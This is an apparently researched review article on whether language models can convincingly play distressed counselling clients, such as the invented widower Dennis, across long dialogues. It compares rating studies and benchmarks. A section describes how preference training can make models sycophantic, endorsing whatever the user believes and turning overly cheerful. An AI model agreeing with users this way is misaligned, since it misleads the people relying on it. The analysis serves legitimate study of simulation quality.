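# Can language models simulate emotional distress, grief and a consistent persona over long dialogues?

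## Simulated clients and what "convincing" can mean

A simulated client is a language model playing a person who seeks help, such as a student with panic attacks, a child whose classmates bully her, or a man whose wife has just died. In medical settings it is usually called a simulated patient. Someone types to the model as a counsellor would, and the model answers in character. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) name three uses in *PATIENTACT*. Novice counsellors practise on simulated clients before they see real ones. Developers test AI therapists on them. Researchers also use them to produce counselling transcripts in bulk to train other models, because real transcripts are confidential and expensive to prepare.

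Testing AI therapists and producing counselling data both need more conversations than human volunteers could supply. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), simulated clients talked to AI therapists and then filled in questionnaires that clinical psychologists give to real clients. The questionnaires covered the session's outcome, the working relationship and the client's own feelings. Human stand-ins would have repeatedly faced possibly harmful AI output. GPT-4o wrote both sides of all 2,173 counselling conversations in CACTUS, one of ten datasets that *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares.

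### What simulated clients replace

Before language models, a trainee who wanted a practice client could usually get an actor or a classmate. The actor is a standardised patient, a person who has trained to portray a clinical case the same way each time. The medical educator Howard Barrows introduced the method in Los Angeles in 1963, under the name "programmed patients", according to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*. Hamilton, Molzahn and McLemore (2024), in *The Evolution From Standardized to Virtual Patients in Medical Education*, trace the later name to the psychometrician Geoff Norman, who wanted to stress that the clinical problem does not vary from one student to the next. (Medical teachers also call such actors "simulated patients", as *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* explains, so in older papers the phrase usually means a human being.)

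Standardised patients, the actors who play clients in training, cost money, get tired, and vary more than the word "standardised" suggests. Counselling courses use them sparingly. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) cites a review of 28 studies of courses in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for change. Half the courses used role-play and 18 per cent used standardised patients. At a Dutch child helpline, one trainee plays the child and another the counsellor. *Lilobot* (Grundmann, Al Owayyed and colleagues, 2025) describes this as slow and hard to organise. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* (Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues, 2025) adds that practice partners differ in skill, so trainees do not all get the same lesson.

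The alternative to a simulated client is therefore often a tired actor or an embarrassed classmate, so a simulation that is far from perfect could still be useful. But it does not automatically match the actor's main strength, which is consistency from one student to the next. A model's replies are partly random, so two students with the same case will have different conversations.

Computer clients are much older than language models. In 1971 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built PARRY, a program that played a paranoid man. It classified each message from the interviewer as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, raised or lowered its scores for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from prewritten lists (Colby and Hilf, 1972, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*). Later, medical schools adopted virtual patients, programs that took a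 student through a scripted case, sometimes with branches. Tanana, Soma and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Evaluation of ClientBot*, trained a neural network on 2,354 psychotherapy transcripts to play a client, but its answers could be incoherent and shorter than a real client's. By 2023 researchers were simply telling ChatGPT to act as a patient. PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh followed in 2024. PATIENT-Ψ gives the model a map of the client's beliefs in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, and Roleplay-doh turns experts' comments into written rules for the client's behaviour.

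### From text predictor to distressed client

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens so far. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

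Language models learn to play people during pretraining, when developers adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of human writing well. That writing includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews, which are full of characters. Predicting what a bereaved man will say next takes some grasp of what he believes and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pretrained model to an author who can write a vast cast of personas. A persona is the character a model plays, with a history, beliefs, feelings and a manner of speaking.

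Developers next train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful, polite and safe replies. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines one of the characters the model can play and leaves the others available. But a chat system normally replies by writing the Assistant's turns, so a model simulating a client has to sound sullen, evasive or hopeless in the same turns where training rewarded it for being useful. Assistant bias is the tendency of a model to keep behaving like a helpful assistant while playing someone else. One result is the over-compliant client (some papers say "sycophantic"), who discloses, agrees and recovers too readily.

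The profile is a written description of the persona that steers the model towards one client. The designer usually puts it in the prompt, before the conversation. Wang and colleagues' profiles contain a sentence on the client's problems, another on the reasons for coming, a selection from 61 symptoms, and graded traits such as neuroticism, unwillingness to express emotion and resistance to the therapist. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues built Client101, a practice tool with one depressed and one anxious client. They wrote its GPT-4 prompts from textbook vignettes and clinical guidelines, then revised them over five sessions with a therapist.

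Then the talking starts. A turn is one message by one speaker. At each of the client's turns the model receives the profile together with the transcript so far, and writes what comes next. It has no other memory of the conversation unless the designer adds one. (Client101 stored old messages in a database and condensed them so that they still fitted into the model's input.)

The character exists only as far as the text has fixed it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it and then gives up, the model will name something that fits its answers. If it generates that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one. The researchers point out that recording the object in a hidden note would fix this. Similarly, a client profile may not say what a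 widower's wife died of. The cause is undetermined until a line mentions, say, cancer, and every later line has to agree with that.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied the part beforehand. As the transcript grows, the conversation can extend or overwrite the few paragraphs it started from. This can lead to persona drift, a change in the portrayed persona that nothing in the dialogue justifies. A client who opens up because the counsellor has earned their trust does not count as drifting.

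A study of simulated clients examines behaviour, so it can show how well a model portrays distress but cannot settle whether the model feels anything. PARRY had a variable for fear, but we need not suppose that the program was afraid when the value rose. A modern model writes far better dialogue, which does not establish feelings either. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to discuss the beliefs and goals of a character in a model's story, and more fraught to attribute them to the model. Shanahan and colleagues go further and deny that the underlying model has any beliefs or goals of its own.

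### Three standards under one word

A simulated client may be convincing in three senses. A rater may find it plausible. It may have profile fidelity, meaning that its lines match its profile throughout the dialogue. Or simulated clients may resemble real ones as a group, which can't be judged from a single transcript. Studies often test one of these and write as if they had tested another.

Dennis, an invented client, is a 71-year-old retired bus driver. His wife Maureen died five weeks ago while he was parking the car, and he has told nobody that this torments him. When anyone mentions her, he changes the subject to practical matters. He and his daughter are not speaking. The counsellor asks how the evenings are. "I put the news on," says Dennis, "and then I just sort of leave it on." The counsellor asks whether he and Maureen used to watch it together. "She couldn't stand the weatherman,"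 he says. "Boiler's playing up, mind. I've got a fella coming Thursday."

So far Dennis is plausible and matches his profile. A few turns later the counsellor remarks that five weeks is not very long. "You're right," says Dennis. "I've been avoiding my guilt about the car, and I think ringing my daughter would be a good first step." A rater who sees only this message may well accept it, since some widowers do talk like that. But it fits the profile badly, because Dennis reveals his secret and drops his quarrel after only a brief remark about how recent his loss is.

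A simulated client can also fail in the opposite way, by reciting the profile. Suppose he had opened with, "I feel guilty because I was parking the car when Maureen died, and I cope by changing the subject to practical matters." This includes the facts in the profile, but no counsellor would mistake it for a real person talking.

Suppose a designer fixes both faults, and Dennis stays consistent about his weatherman and his boiler for forty turns. A training course then generates fifty widowers from the same pattern. Every one leaves the television on, mentions a household repair, and goes quiet when the counsellor says his wife's name. Each transcript can satisfy a rater and match its profile, but as a group the fifty are much more alike than real widowers are.

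Published results also depend on what counts as convincing. PARRY passed a test of plausibility in which Colby and Hilf sent psychiatrists two transcripts, one from a paranoid patient and one from the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 correctly identified the patient, about what guessing would produce. Yet the program chose its replies from prewritten lists, and its makers conceded that it would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves. Client101, which used GPT-4, also had mixed results. In 14 of 15 sessions with its anxious client, the professional who held the session found the client's story coherent and convincing. But the simulated client's language differed significantly from that in 42 online therapy sessions with people who had anxiety on three of eight features, including the use of negative emotion words.

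Measuring profile fidelity requires comparing the dialogue with the description behind it. Wang and colleagues had a model extract a fresh profile from each new dialogue and compared it with the original, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and spurious items and has a maximum of 1. Clients played by GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 on symptoms and 0.60 on traits, while those played by Llama 3 70B scored 0.85 and 0.78. Both of these older models therefore reproduced the client's symptoms more faithfully than the client's traits. Other researchers have since proposed their own consistency measures, many of which use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels dialogues. These judges need checking, because, as Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) point out in *PSI-Bench*, the judge's fidelity scores and the experts' ratings moved in opposite directions in the original PATIENT-Ψ study.

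Some recent studies score these questions separately. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians audited 32 simulated consultations in general practice. They judged whether a real patient could have said each patient turn, and whether the patient behaved as the persona required over each whole dialogue. The scores were 93.8 per cent for turns and 87.5 per cent for dialogues. The size of the gap means little because the units differ, but a simulated patient can evidently produce a series of plausible turns and still fail to follow the persona. The rating form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) has separate items for fidelity to the source case, emotional realism and overall authenticity. In *SimAI* (2026), raters score authenticity, role consistency and resemblance to typical help-seekers separately.

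That last item doesn't test group realism, because a rater who has met one client can only say whether that client was typical. Fifty typical clients would all score well, even if they were unrealistically alike. Detecting that sameness requires comparing many simulated clients with many real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) made this comparison using symptom questionnaires that 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, filled in as patients. Two answer sheets from one model differed 1.5 to 11 times less than two from real people with the same total score. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) describes the same problem in simulations of whole populations, as a gap between "micro-level believability" (each agent behaves plausibly) and "macro-level veridicality" (the population as a whole is true to life).

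Groups can also differ in how their members change. A distress trajectory is how a client's distress changes from the first turn to the last, and responsiveness is how far the client's next emotional state depends on what the counsellor just said. Gong and colleagues, whose datasets include dialogues by GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, found that synthetic conversations often end with the client in a believable emotional state, but the client's responsiveness is too low. Like a real client, Dennis might feel better by the end of the hour, but he might have improved no matter what the counsellor said.

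Most real counselling sessions are unavailable for privacy reasons, so Hoang and colleagues used crowd-sourced and acted conversations as their human reference, and *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) used role-players. A model that matches an actor may be fit to replace the actor, but the match doesn't show whether either resembles a person in distress.

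Researchers disagree about how far models meet these standards and what holds them back. One view is that models are already convincing. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) supports this view: 50 students recognised only 42 per cent of GPT-4o's patient dialogues as artificial, although the human "patients" were doctors acting out mostly respiratory complaints. Others hold that assistant training makes simulated clients too agreeable, and cite results like those of Hoang and colleagues, whose simulated depressed patients moved towards positive feeling within a few turns. *The Average Patient* is consistent with a third view, that models play stereotypes, so a simulated client can stay in character but the character is always the same typical sufferer. Sabour and colleagues blame shallow profiles and simulators that treat every secret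 as equally easy to reveal, which are faults that better design can fix.

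## The view that language models are already convincing

Clinicians who talk to simulated clients, or read their transcripts, usually rate them well above the middle of the scale. People asked which of two patients is the machine often get it wrong. Both results have held up across several models since 2024, and some researchers conclude that simulated clients are good enough to use now. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, for example, think their findings support using GPT-4o patients to teach communication skills.

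### Readers who miss the machine

The most direct evidence for this view is a blind test that Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues published in November 2026. They used transcripts of 44 practice consultations about respiratory complaints in Canada, in which senior medical students played the doctor and resident doctors played the patient. They turned each consultation into an illness script, a form that lists the patient's symptoms, history, medicines and habits. They then gave GPT-4o the script, followed by the original doctor's questions one at a time, so that every question had one answer from a person and one from the model.

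Two expert reviewers checked 1,094 of the model's question-and-answer turns and found 96.6 per cent accurate and appropriate. The most common fault was invented facts, which appeared in 2.8 per cent of turns.

Fifty psychology undergraduates then judged 20 excerpts, ten with a human patient and ten with GPT-4o. They correctly identified 81 per cent of the human excerpts but only 42 per cent of GPT-4o's. Half of the students had first read a four-sentence hint that a computer's answers tend to be more formal and structured, avoid "um" and "ah", repeat fewer words, and sometimes run longer. The hint raised correct identification of GPT-4o's excerpts from 32 to 52 per cent but made no significant difference for the human ones.

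| Share of excerpts | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o patients judged human | 68% | 48% |
| Human patients judged human | 78% | 85% |
| All excerpts judged correctly | 55% | 68% |

Readers without help accepted two thirds of the model's patients as people, and those who knew what to look for still accepted nearly half. The researchers say GPT-4o met the classical criterion for passing a Turing test, because students identified fewer than 50 per cent of its excerpts.

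That criterion makes the model look more convincing than it is, because students without the hint answered "human" for 73 per cent of all excerpts. Someone who always answered "human" would detect none of GPT-4o's patients, however clumsy they were. Comparing how often each kind of patient passed as human is more informative. The real people passed more often than GPT-4o's patients, by 10 percentage points without the hint and by 36 with it. The hint's four sentences of advice made students much better at telling the two apart. A trainee who practised on the system every week would probably notice the same habits without any advice.

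The choice of material also helped GPT-4o. In much of such a consultation, the doctor goes through a list of symptoms (runny nose, sore throat, night sweats) and the patient says no. This leaves little room for a person and a model to differ, and none of the doctors playing patients had to sound bereaved or ashamed. The doctor's lines were also fixed in advance, so GPT-4o's answers couldn't change the next question, whereas in counselling each side keeps reacting to the other.

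Even in this test, GPT-4o's language was less expressive than the human patients'. Across the full consultations, it used 2,126 interjections such as "oh" and "hmm", against their 2,651, and it used fewer adverbs. The researchers read this as a gap in emotional realism. Their test shows that a 2024 model could answer a doctor's questions much as a person would, at least in excerpts, but it provides very little evidence about whether people would find the model's despair believable after forty turns.

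### Clinicians who rate them highly

Studies of counselling bear more directly on distress, and their raters have met real clients. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) recruited 20 practitioners, each with a relevant graduate degree and experience with at least five patients. Each practitioner held two conversations with GPT-4 clients built on maps of a client's beliefs, and two with plain GPT-4, which had only a general description of a depressed or anxious patient. The belief-map clients averaged 4.10 out of 5 for likeness to real patients. Plain GPT-4 gave so much information unprompted that one practitioner found it "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

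Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Roleplay-doh*, asked 25 counsellors to recreate a difficult client from their own past. Each counsellor made two versions with GPT-4, one with only a written description and one that also had rules the software drew from the counsellor's criticisms of its replies. On a 7-point scale, the counsellors rated the description-only version 5.24 for authenticity and the version with rules 0.80 higher. They rated both versions above 6 for staying in role.

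The models in these two studies are now outdated, but later studies have mostly had similar results. In *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez and colleagues, 2025), two clinical psychologists who had not helped with the design talked to 12 personas whose depression ranged from minimal to severe. Their ratings averaged 3.92 out of 5, with higher scores for fluency (4.4) than for humanness (3.6).

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients for clinical red-teaming, which means searching an AI therapist for harmful behaviour before real patients use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro played 15 people with alcohol use disorder. Before each reply, the model generated private reasoning about how the patient would take the therapist's message and updated scores for ten states, such as hopelessness and craving. Six professionals and three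 graduate students read 30 transcripts of first sessions and gave the patients a composite score of 3.77 out of 5.

The newest model received the highest ratings. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, two psychology experts interviewed GPT-5.6 Terra as it played the patients in 30 psychiatric cases. Each patient had two versions, one based on the raw case notes and one on a profile from PsyCPG, a procedure that expands the notes into a life story and a list of facts, each marked with how readily the patient should reveal it. Neither expert knew which version was answering. The PsyCPG patients scored 4.50 out of 5 for authenticity, compared with 3.47 for the raw-case patients. The experts flagged at least one error in 4 of the 30 PsyCPG interviews and in 16 of the 30 raw-case interviews.

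| Simulated clients | Model | Raters | Length of dialogue | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATIENT-Ψ, Wang and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 | 20 practitioners, who talked to the clients | Four conversations and questionnaires in 60–90 minutes | 4.10 of 5, likeness to real patients |
| Roleplay-doh, Louie and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 | 25 counsellors, who created the clients | Feedback stopped before the conversation's natural end | 6.04 of 7, authenticity with rules |
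| TalkDep, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Unstated | 2 psychologists, who talked to all 12 personas | Unstated | 3.92 of 5, mean of seven items |
| Red-teaming patients, Steenstra and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 professionals and students, who read transcripts | Up to 48 turns by each speaker | 3.77 of 5, mean of eight items |
| PsyCPG, *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 psychology experts, who interviewed the patients | At most 16 exchanges | 4.50 of 5, authenticity |

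### A score without a human beside it

None of these five studies evaluated a human client in the same way, so we don't know what a real client or a good actor would have scored on the same form. A score of 3.92 would be mediocre if actors got 4.8, but excellent if they got 3.7. We can't assume that humans would get top marks, because even the human patients in the blind test passed as human only 81 per cent of the time.

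The ratings are better evidence for comparing two simulations. The PsyCPG experts used the same form for the same cases and the same model, so the rise from 3.47 to 4.50 probably reflects a real improvement, although nobody has validated the form. The study does not claim that its patients are equivalent to real ones.

Without a human client for comparison, raters rely on their memories of people they have met, which differ from rater to rater. One practitioner who tried PATIENT-Ψ wanted the client to name emotions more explicitly. Another, who works with people in prison, said those clients tend not to use feeling words at all. When Louie and colleagues first asked counsellors for a "realistic" client, the request confused them because they had met many kinds of people, all of them real. A clinician in the red-teaming study called one patient "very real" and mentioned having a client of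 the same age. A high rating given this way means the simulated client falls within the range of people the rater has met.

The raters' knowledge of the set-up matters too. In the red-teaming study they read the patient's profile and private reasoning along with the transcript, and some of their praise was for how well the patient matched the profile. The item closest to a blind test, on whether the patient could be mistaken for a real one, received the lowest score of the eight, 3.47. One rater said a patient talked "like a dramatic Disney movie", though she allowed that people may well be more dramatic when they type. Another complained that patient and therapist got stuck arguing in metaphors.

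People who build a simulation also tend to like it more than others do. In Roleplay-doh, the expert rules raised authenticity ratings by 0.80 when the clients' creators did the rating. The gain was 0.31 when five of the counsellors rated transcripts without knowing which version they were reading.

Perhaps the most awkward result for the optimists comes from a 2026 study by Rueda, Al-Shamali and colleagues, *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool*. GPT-4.1-mini played psychiatric patients, most of them depressed, in interviews modelled on a 55-minute Canadian examination. Five members of the clinical research team gave the patients 4.60 out of 5 for conveying emotional distress. Nine psychiatry residents gave them 2.78, yet all nine gave full marks for how well the answers matched typical symptoms of depression. (One of the nine had exchanged little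 more than greetings with the patient, so the unanimous 5 deserves some caution.)

Some of the disappointment was about the interface. Four residents only typed, because nobody had told them they could speak, and the lowest scores came from people who typed. The residents recognised the depression, but many didn't feel that the patient was suffering. A single question about "realism" would have hidden this difference, since a rater can answer it by thinking about symptoms.

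*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a smaller pilot, gives a more favourable picture of emotional manner. Six psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed simulated patients for about 20 minutes, sending between 14 and 37 messages. One found the patient slightly realistic, four moderately realistic and one very realistic. Four of the six independently described guardedness, minimising or a narrow range of emotion, which the script had specified. So a model can play a guarded patient convincingly for 20 minutes, though this is probably easier in a text chat than playing one who is breaking down, because reticence needs few words.

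The other weakness of this evidence is that the conversations were short. The longest were the red-teaming sessions, with up to 48 turns a side, and the raters read those rather than taking part. The PsyCPG interviews stopped after 16 exchanges. In Roleplay-doh, the counsellors had to stop giving feedback before the conversation had reached its natural end. High scores from such short conversations don't show whether a simulated client would stay convincing for an hour.

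### Actors are not in distress either

Defenders of present simulations can accept most of this and keep their main point. A standardised patient isn't distressed either. A course that uses actors and classmates already accepts imitation, so it seems unfair to require real distress only from a model.

Some evidence suggests that the existing standard is low. The experts whom Wang and colleagues interviewed before building PATIENT-Ψ all said that their training had not prepared them properly for real patients, and they called role-play with peers unrealistic. In the main study, practitioners compared the realism of different methods on a scale from −2 to 2. They put PATIENT-Ψ 1.3 points ahead of traditional training and plain GPT-4 0.7 points ahead, even though GPT-4's client sounded like a therapist. However, they made these comparisons from memory, and "traditional" meant things like classmates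 and textbook examples rather than trained actors.

Steenstra and colleagues raise a related problem with the actors. They report that no study has shown that assessments with standardised patients can detect or predict harm from therapy, and that the evidence linking skill in role-play to results with clients is sparse and mixed. Any requirement to prove that simulated clients resemble real ones should apply to human actors too.

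The defenders can also say that a simulated client can be useful for training without being indistinguishable from a person. Suppose a trainee tells Dennis, three messages in, that Maureen wouldn't have wanted him to be sad. The trainee needs to see him change the subject to the boiler, whether or not a panel of undergraduates would take him for a real widower. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, had 12 trained peer supporters chat with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings and found that the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early, which are mistakes a supervisor would want a practice session to reveal. Both the supporters and the professionals saw potential for training.

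Some exercises depend even less on the client's manner. Trainees who use PATIENT-Ψ try to work out the client's beliefs from the conversation, then compare their answer with the map the model was following. This requires the client to behave as the map implies, and the practitioners judged 97 per cent of the clients at least moderately accurate.

This is a good reply to anyone who insists on indistinguishability. But if usefulness is the standard, the defenders need to show what trainees can do afterwards, and most of these studies collected opinions instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceived improvement, after two sessions. A randomised trial of counsellor training has since measured skills directly.

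The reply is also weaker when the simulated client's job is to test an AI therapist. Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers can't reveal slow psychological harm, because they are only playing patients and the therapy doesn't really affect them. It doesn't affect Gemini in that way either. When the simulated patient's hopelessness score rises from 4 to 5, the model is predicting how a person would react, and the test is worth running only if people do react that way.

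A practice client used in training has to be difficult in the ways that real clients are. Judges who read the Roleplay-doh transcripts without knowing the version gave the clients built from descriptions alone 5.05 out of 7 for readiness as a training partner, but 2.13 for challenging the counsellor. Adding expert rules raised the second score by only 0.22, even though the counsellors had modelled every client on a case they remembered as hard.

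## The view that assistant training makes simulated clients too agreeable

Counsellors who used Roleplay-doh to model simulated clients on their most difficult cases got clients who posed little challenge. Many researchers blame assistant training, which rewards cooperation, clarity and a positive tone. People in distress are often guarded, say little and don't take advice. If the trained habits persist when a model plays a client, further assistant training won't improve the simulation and might make it worse.

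### How training could produce an agreeable client

In a common form of assistant training, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards replies with a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more likely to endorse whatever the user believes. Consider the replies a model might give before this training. Let $a$ be 1 for a reply that endorses the user's belief and 0 for one that doesn't, let $r$ be the learned reward, and let $p$ be the share of replies that endorse. To a first approximation, training increases agreement when the covariance of $a$ and $r$ is positive:

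$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[r \mid a=0]\big) > 0$$

As long as the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't, $p(1-p)$ is positive, so whether training makes agreement more or less likely depends only on whether agreeing replies earn more reward on average. They can earn more if the people who compared the replies were biased toward agreement.

This analysis is about users and assistants, but it plausibly applies to counselling practice, where the counsellor takes the user's place. A reframing such as "perhaps you did all you could for her" is then a belief stated by the user, which the model has been trained to endorse.

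Training may favour cheerfulness in a similar way. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the replies people preferred in two widely used collections of human preferences, PRISM and UltraFeedback, were significantly more positive in tone than the others. They also had eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Llama 4, hold chatroom conversations in assigned roles. These simulated chats were more positive than chats between people and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation.

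Bian and colleagues call the link between the preference data and the chats correlational. The bias also varied by model, at least in casual conversation. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the rest, and o3's tone did not differ significantly from that of one of the two human datasets.

### What an over-compliant client does

Counsellors call the missing behaviour "resistance". *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the counselling literature, in which a client resists by disclosing less than the counsellor asked for, or nothing, because disclosing would cause discomfort or anxiety. Nearly all real clients do this to some degree.

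Over-compliant clients do it very little, and can even resolve their core problems within a single session, as *PATIENTACT* notes. An over-compliant Dennis would mention the car park in his first reply. When the counsellor suggested that nobody could have known, he would say he had never looked at it like that, thank her, and announce that he felt lighter. A real widower might do any one of these things on a good day. It's much harder to believe in one who does all of them within ten minutes of meeting a stranger. (Some synthetic clients have the opposite fault and stay stuck in distress whatever the counsellor does.)

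Liu and colleagues measured how often simulated clients cooperated with SoulChat2.0, a model trained for counselling. They tested four simulators, each playing 50 clients in full sessions. Clients from PATIENT-Ψ cooperated in 88 per cent of their replies, compared with 79 per cent for AnnaAgent, which injects a random emotion at each turn, and 62 per cent for a simulator with a setting for low receptiveness. The rate was 61 per cent for ResistClient, the researchers' own version of Qwen3-8B trained on dialogues with resistance. Sessions averaged 11 turns with PATIENT-Ψ and 18 with ResistClient. Without a figure for real clients, we can't tell which rate is right, but the differences show that a simulator's design strongly affects how compliant its clients are.

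### Sixteen turns with a depressed patient

The most detailed measurements come from PSI-Bench, in which Hoang and colleagues compared simulated depressed patients with human ones. Their reference collection has 1,398 conversations: 923 typed chats between crowdworkers, 308 counselling transcripts and 167 transcripts of motivational interviewing. Each conversation comes with a profile of the person seeking help. Seven assistant-trained models from 2024 and 2025 played patients based on these profiles, each using two simulation frameworks, PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 30B. Another copy of gpt-oss-20b played the therapist, and conversations had at most 16 patient turns.

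An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, then sorted every patient message into a stage. In the "problem" stage, the patient feels stuck and describes troubles without insight. In "transition", the patient has begun to reflect, and "change" covers new understanding, hope and active plans. Small talk and procedural replies count as "filler". The judge also labelled each message's valence (whether its main feeling was positive, negative or neutral).

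The human patients progressed slowly, and more than 40 per cent were still in the problem stage throughout the first 16 turns. The simulated patients also started in that stage, but moved on to the transition and change stages at around turn 3. Their messages were strongly negative at first and then became rapidly more positive by the fourth turn. Among the human patients, negative feeling never dominated in this way and faded gradually. Their positive messages became slightly more common, then declined as neutral ones increased.

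| Measure | Human patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Over 40% in "problem" through turn 16 | Leave "problem" at about turn 3 |
| Neutral messages | About 30–50% at any turn | Hardly any after the first turn |
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Variety of vocabulary, average | 66 | 58–118 |
| Variety of vocabulary, spread between patients | 24 | 7–10 |

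To score the progression, Hoang and colleagues compared the mix of labels among simulated patients at each turn, $\psi_i$, with the mix among human patients, $r_i$. They averaged the difference over $T = 16$ turns:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{JSD}(\psi_i \parallel r_i)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The researchers subtracted the result from 100 to get a similarity score, and the 14 combinations scored between 43 and 71 on stages. This measure compares whole groups turn by turn, without following individual patients or considering what the therapist has just said. A simulated patient who improved for no reason would therefore not lower the score if enough human patients had improved by the same turn.

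The vocabulary figures in the table give the average number of words a patient uses before the share of distinct words falls to 72 per cent, so a higher figure means less repetition. Most simulated patients repeated themselves less than the human ones, although depressed people tend to repeat words and ideas. The simulated patients also differed much less from one another, with a standard deviation of no more than 10 in any group, compared with 24 among the human patients.

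Assistant training may also contribute to this uniformity. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict people's answers to questions, compares base models, which are only pretrained, with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions did better on questions where most people give the same answer, but worse where people disagree widely. This suggests that the training helps a model portray what most people would say, but makes it worse at portraying how much they vary.

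In PSI-Bench, the simulation framework affected scores more than model size did. PATIENT-Ψ had a higher overall score than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models, and the two frameworks nearly tied when using Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models did not reliably score higher. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss beat the 120-billion one in both frameworks, while the smaller Llama beat the larger one in PATIENT-Ψ but lost to it in Roleplay-doh. Hoang and colleagues suspect that larger models write patients who are too coherent and self-aware, so they sound like therapists.

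The choice of model still matters. Switching frameworks changed a model's overall score by about 8 points out of 100 on average, but the best and worst models were 15 points apart in PATIENT-Ψ and 22 apart in Roleplay-doh. A better overall score doesn't guarantee a more resistant client, because PSI-Bench doesn't measure resistance. PATIENT-Ψ came out ahead on PSI-Bench but was the most compliant of the four simulators that Liu and colleagues tested.

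### What the 20 professionals confirmed

Hoang and colleagues checked their results with 20 professionals, mostly psychologists and social workers. The professionals saw a profile, the human conversation it was based on and two simulated conversations, and chose the simulated patient who communicated more like a real one. Their majority choices agreed with the PSI-Bench ranking 92 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

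This strongly supports the broad ranking, but the comparison was fairly easy because the researchers only paired combinations at least four ranks apart. The professionals also saw only the first three patient messages, so their choices can't confirm that the simulated patients recovered too fast over 16 turns. They agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.43), which the majority vote doesn't show.

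A separate task provides better evidence on recovery. The professionals labelled individual messages, and their majority labels agreed with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.70 for stages and 0.73 for valence, so the judge applied the labels roughly as the professionals would.

The professionals found some patients less realistic because they sounded polished and told a coherent story with few hesitations. These patients also understood themselves unusually well for people at the start of therapy, and they proposed coping strategies before anyone had helped them. But one professional preferred a patient because the messages mixed hope with anxiety. Removing every hopeful remark would make simulated clients unrealistic in a different way.

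### Acted patients and an encouraging therapist

PSI-Bench relies on crowd-sourced and acted conversations, which are a doubtful model of depression. This weakens its comparison of message length most, because people typing to a stranger online write short messages, while a client in a consulting room may talk for several minutes without stopping. The neutral messages could also reflect the habits of online chat, or boredom, more than depression. We should therefore be wary of treating 18 words as the right length for a depressed person's reply.

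The slow recovery of the human patients is harder to attribute to the use of actors and crowdworkers, who have no obvious reason to stay distressed for longer than people who are really depressed. They might even cheer up sooner to bring the conversation to a tidy end, in which case the gap between simulated and real clients would be wider than PSI-Bench suggests. But the people helping them may have been less skilled than a therapist, and poor help could have prolonged their distress.

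Another problem is that the simulated therapist may have pushed patients towards a resolution. In one published example, a parent who fears losing custody of the children says that everything feels messed up. The therapist asks three questions at once, including what a small step towards feeling more grounded might look like, and the patient suggests taking a few minutes each day to breathe. A real parent might well have given a similar answer. Three questions also call for a long reply, so the therapist could have contributed to the patients' wordiness.

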